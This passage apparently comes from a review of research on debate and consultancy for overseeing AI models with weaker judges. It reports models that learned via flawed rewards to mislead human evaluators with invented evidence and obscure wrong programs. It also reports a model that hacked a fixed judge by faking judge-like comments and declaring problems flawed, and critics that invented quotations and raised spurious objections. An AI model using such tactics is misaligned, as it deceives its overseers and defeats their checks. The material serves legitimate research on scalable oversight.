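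They propose measuring the incentive directly. Let *p*_T be the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the consultant defends it, and *p*_F the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the consultant defends that one. Then

agent score difference = log *p*_T − log *p*_F

If the result is positive, the consultant gets more reward by defending the truth. The two probabilities come from separate sessions, so they don't have to add up to 1.

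Suppose a judge assigns probability 0.7 to the true answer when the consultant defends it, and 0.6 to the false answer when the consultant defends that instead. In assigned consultancy, this judge accepts both and is right only half the time. The consultant still scores 0.15 higher for defending the truth, using natural logarithms, so training would push a consultant that can choose its answer towards the truth. If the probabilities were swapped, the judge would still be right half the time, but training would push the consultant towards the false answer.

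Accuracy misses this difference because it records only whether a probability is above 50%. If the reward depended only on whether the judge accepted the answer, accuracy in assigned consultancy would show the average incentive, since it depends on the gap between true and false acceptance. The people in Rahman and colleagues' experiment accepted 84% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, so right answers would have been rewarded 21 percentage points more often. The wrong answer could still earn more reward on some questions, and by Roger's argument a fully trained consultant would defend it on those questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work also look at the worst cases.

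Their experiment used a version of the measure without logarithms, which are infinite at a probability of zero. Its formula is 2 × (*p*_T − *p*_F), so half a score is the difference between the two probabilities.

| What the judge sees | Score difference | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 1.235 | 62 points |
| One argument for one answer | 1.229 | 61 points |
| Consultancy with questions | 0.283 to 0.367 | 14 to 18 points |
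| Debate | 1.366 to 1.423 | 68 to 71 points |

The first row represents training a model to agree with what the judge already believes, and the second represents a simple form of RLHF. Truth was rewarded more in every row, but consultancy gave by far the weakest incentive to be truthful. The consultants' different instructions may explain part of the shortfall. It is fairer to compare the debaters with the models that wrote a single argument, because both had the same instructions, and debate's advantage over those models is modest.

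The researchers also checked whether the incentive grew as models became better at winning over the judge. It did in debate and with single arguments, but they found no significant trend in consultancy. They tested only five versions of the stronger models and trained none of them, so their results depend on the assumption that a model told to defend a falsehood behaves like one that has learned to do so.

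### Training on assigned answers

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained consultants. The researchers first had Llama 3 8B, a small model, imitate transcripts of debates by people and GPT-4. They then trained one version to win debates and another to convince the judge as a consultant, about stories that the judge could not read. The judge asked no questions in either setting.

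The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which originally agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. The researchers first trained it on human judgements from earlier experiments so that it would agree less often and be better calibrated.

They trained the consultant with a form of direct preference optimization, which compares pairs of texts and makes the better one more likely. The consultant wrote two speeches in favour of the same answer, and the reward for each, *r*₁ or *r*₂, was the judge's expected final confidence in that answer. Training aimed for the consultant to prefer the first speech with probability

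1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

If the judge's confidence was 60% after one speech and 50% after the other, the target was a 73% preference for the first. Small differences in persuasiveness therefore noticeably affected what the consultant learned.

Training raised the consultant's win rate from 36% to about 50%, but judge accuracy showed no clear trend. In debates, training the debaters raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). The test covered 433 questions.

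The two models also learned to argue differently. By the end of training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech was repeated from its first. The researchers then tested the same models with GPT-4o, which they had not trained as a judge. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but this link was much weaker for consultants (0.51). The consultant had apparently learned some habits that worked mainly on the judge used in its training.

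Both speeches in each pair defended the same assigned answer, so the consultant could never get a higher reward by switching to the correct one. The experiment shows how training changed its arguments, but not which answers it would have learned to choose.

#### Double consultancy

The same study tested how much of debate's advantage comes from the judge hearing both sides. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a case for each answer in separate sessions, and the researchers average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant sees the other's case. Both methods evaluate the same trained consultant, with no change to its training.

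| Method | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Double consultancy closed most of the gap, so the judge benefited mainly from being able to compare a case for each answer. Rebuttals seem to have contributed little, since judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, where the debaters couldn't reply to each other, as after two-turn debates.

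Ensembled consultancy is also closely related to the incentive measure. Averaging the two sessions gives the true answer a probability of

½ × (*p*_T + 1 − *p*_F)

which is above 50% exactly when *p*_T is larger than *p*_F. For the judge with 0.7 and 0.6, it is 55%, so the ensemble gets the question right although single consultancy would be right only half the time. The 72% in the table is thus roughly the share of questions on which truth would have paid more with this judge. A consultant that could choose its answer and predict the judge perfectly would learn to defend the wrong answer on the other 28%. This is only a rough estimate, since further training would change the arguments for both answers.

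### Rewards based on human approval

Wen and colleagues let the model choose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for it, as in open consultancy but without questions from the judge. In a second task, the model wrote programs. People took no part in the training itself. For the passages, the reward came from either a reward model trained on human verdicts about similar arguments or a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which roughly imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

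People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question, with access to the passage, and ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
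| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Human approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. On the passages, the trained models invented or selected evidence more convincingly and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes in judging them.

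But these numbers may be weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected and reran one of the three settings and found no evidence for the original claim, but the other two remain unsettled. The original study is better evidence that a badly flawed reward can teach a model to mislead people than that standard RLHF usually does.

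In *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues tried to make answers easier to check. According to Elasky and colleagues, Kirchner's team repeatedly trained a model to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. Elasky and colleagues point out that this method optimizes for readable reasoning rather than true conclusions. Readable reasoning should make some errors easier to find, but a judge who lacks a relevant fact can still miss an error in a clearly written solution.

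### One model trained against a fixed judge

Newer experiments use stronger models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. In the version closest to open consultancy, the model wrote a solution and the judge assessed it eight times. The model's reward was the share of assessments in which the judge called the final answer correct. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

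The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself, and the model started slightly below that. At first, rewarding the model for convincing this judge raised the model's accuracy to 72.6%, so a weak judge can train a model to do better than the judge. A model rewarded for matching the known answers reached 77.3%.

After peaking, the first model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, much as in the simplified example. The model had learned to write comments that appeared to come from the judge or from an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Over the same period, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became superficial.

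In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a single model learned to hack the judge in every setup they tried. They suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed judge will eventually find the judge's weaknesses, however intelligent the judge is, unless developers add something to prevent it.

Training on only a fifth of the problems made the model hack the judge sooner. This result also suggested that tricks for convincing the judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Kenton and colleagues propose that this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, while each problem may need different mathematics. A judge that is unreliable on a small share of the training questions could therefore cause harm beyond those questions.

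#### Changes that did not help

One alternative was to show the judge two solutions by the same model and reward the one the judge preferred. Kenton and colleagues hoped that a correct solution would help expose a wrong one, but the model hacked this judge faster than it hacked the original one, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness. Comparing two cases made judgements more accurate in double consultancy, but that doesn't necessarily make it safe to use such comparisons as a reward.

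The researchers also had the model write its solution in short numbered steps, so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked at a lower level than without the steps and then fell faster. They speculate that following the format left the model less capacity for the mathematics. Without random checks that the model cannot predict, dividing a solution into steps gives none of the guarantees that Zhang and colleagues proved.

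#### A consultant told to give wrong answers

Kenton and colleagues also told the model to give a wrong final answer, but still rewarded it for convincing the judge. Its accuracy started very low, but it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. After its accuracy peaked at about the same level as that of a model with normal instructions, it began to hack the judge.

This partly supports Roger's hope that rewards for convincing a judge can make even an unwilling consultant defend the truth. For a while, solving the problem was the easier way to convince the judge. But an instruction to answer wrongly is a mild test, because a model that has learned a goal of misleading people might respond differently. Kenton and colleagues leave that case to future work.

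### Adding a critic to the reward

In the debate version of the experiment, a copy of the same model criticized each solution before the judge assessed it. If the solution earned a reward of *r*, the critic earned 1 − *r*, so the critic always gained when the judge rejected the solution. The two roles shared weights and trained together.

The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy reached 74.7% and then largely held steady. That is only about 2 points above the single model's peak, or 45% of the gap to the model trained on known answers. Staying near the peak matters more in practice, because developers often lack the correct answers they would need to decide when to stop training.

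The statistics make the small difference in peaks look more certain than it is, because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate training was also slower and more expensive.

#### Critics that fool the judge

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. Early in training it often agreed that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also complained about trivial ambiguities in the problem. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed.

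Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 50 to 150 words, depending on the run. The cap kept training stable but may stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think a dishonest critic is acceptable if the solutions improve, because developers would release only the model's ability to write the first solution. This argument wouldn't apply if people also relied on the critic for advice.

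A weaker judge made these problems worse. When the judge could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations. Letting the first model reply restored much of the lost accuracy, although that model also started writing in capital letters and making accusations.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, most of which the model had already mastered. The model's answers also became more accurate in that experiment, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse. Guan and Hou report a more negative result in *When Debate Fails*. The models they trained with prover-estimator debate on questions about long texts exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative strategies. Training with an opponent evidently does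 not always make honesty the winning strategy.

The critic may also need to keep learning. In preliminary tests, critics that did not change during training gave results no better than a judge alone. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) likewise train the checker along with the model it checks, so that the model can't exploit a fixed set of weaknesses.

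Convincing a weak judge of the truth is harder than recognising it. Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to reward a critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. It improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too inconsistent to learn from, or that the judge may change its verdict too rarely.

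#### Better verdicts before training

Elasky and colleagues studied the verdicts that a reward would be based on, but didn't train any models. In the pairings where their critic helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions than in consultancy and about as many right ones. If models were rewarded for acceptance, the critic would therefore increase the advantage of right answers over wrong ones.

They argue that accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. But rejecting right answers also narrows the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, so a very strict judge could remove most of the model's incentive to be right.

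Most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first statement. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later exchange 94–99% of the time. The reward could therefore take less compute by using one solution, one critique and one verdict, though Elasky and colleagues caution that longer exchanges might still help during training. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added a mathematics setting and concluded that debate improves on consultancy when the weak judge is above a certain level of capability.

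### Training with a judge who asks for revisions

None of these experiments trained a consultant with a human judge who could question it, send an answer back and then assess the new version. Wen and colleagues' judges saw only finished answers, after training. Carro and colleagues used consultancy to imitate the human verdicts in RLHF, but did not train the consultant on those verdicts. The closest example may be a 2025 method by Kumar and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues describe. It trains a model to correct its own reasoning over two turns. The reward comes from an automatic answer checker, so there is no judge to persuade.

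It is therefore unknown whether a revision loop would teach a consultant to find its own errors or only to satisfy each objection. The answer may depend on how developers give the reward. Suppose the consultant earns a full reward if the judge accepts any of its first *n* versions. The judge accepts a right version with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f* on each look, and the looks are independent. A consultant that always submits right versions then has a higher chance of the reward than one that always submits wrong versions, by

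(1 − *f*)ⁿ − (1 − *t*)ⁿ

With *t* = 80% and *f* = 30%, this advantage is 50 percentage points for one version, 34 for three, 17 for five and 3 for ten. If the judge allows enough revisions, a consultant that keeps revising a wrong answer is rewarded almost as often as one that has the right answer.

Developers could lower the reward for each revision, which would preserve more of the advantage. But the consultant would then lose reward by admitting a mistake in its first answer, so it might learn to defend that answer instead. Rewarding it for admitting mistakes could teach it to include easy errors in its first draft and correct them when asked.

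Experimenters could compare these rewards on questions with known answers. They would need to record whether each revision fixed the real error, changed only what the judge had noticed, or made a correct answer wrong. They would then need to test the consultant with judges who had taken no part in its training. Using people throughout would be expensive because every reward would require a whole conversation. If a model replaced the human judge, it would have to imitate how people's questions and confidence change as the consultant revises its answer, and the consultant could learn to exploit any mistakes in that imitation.
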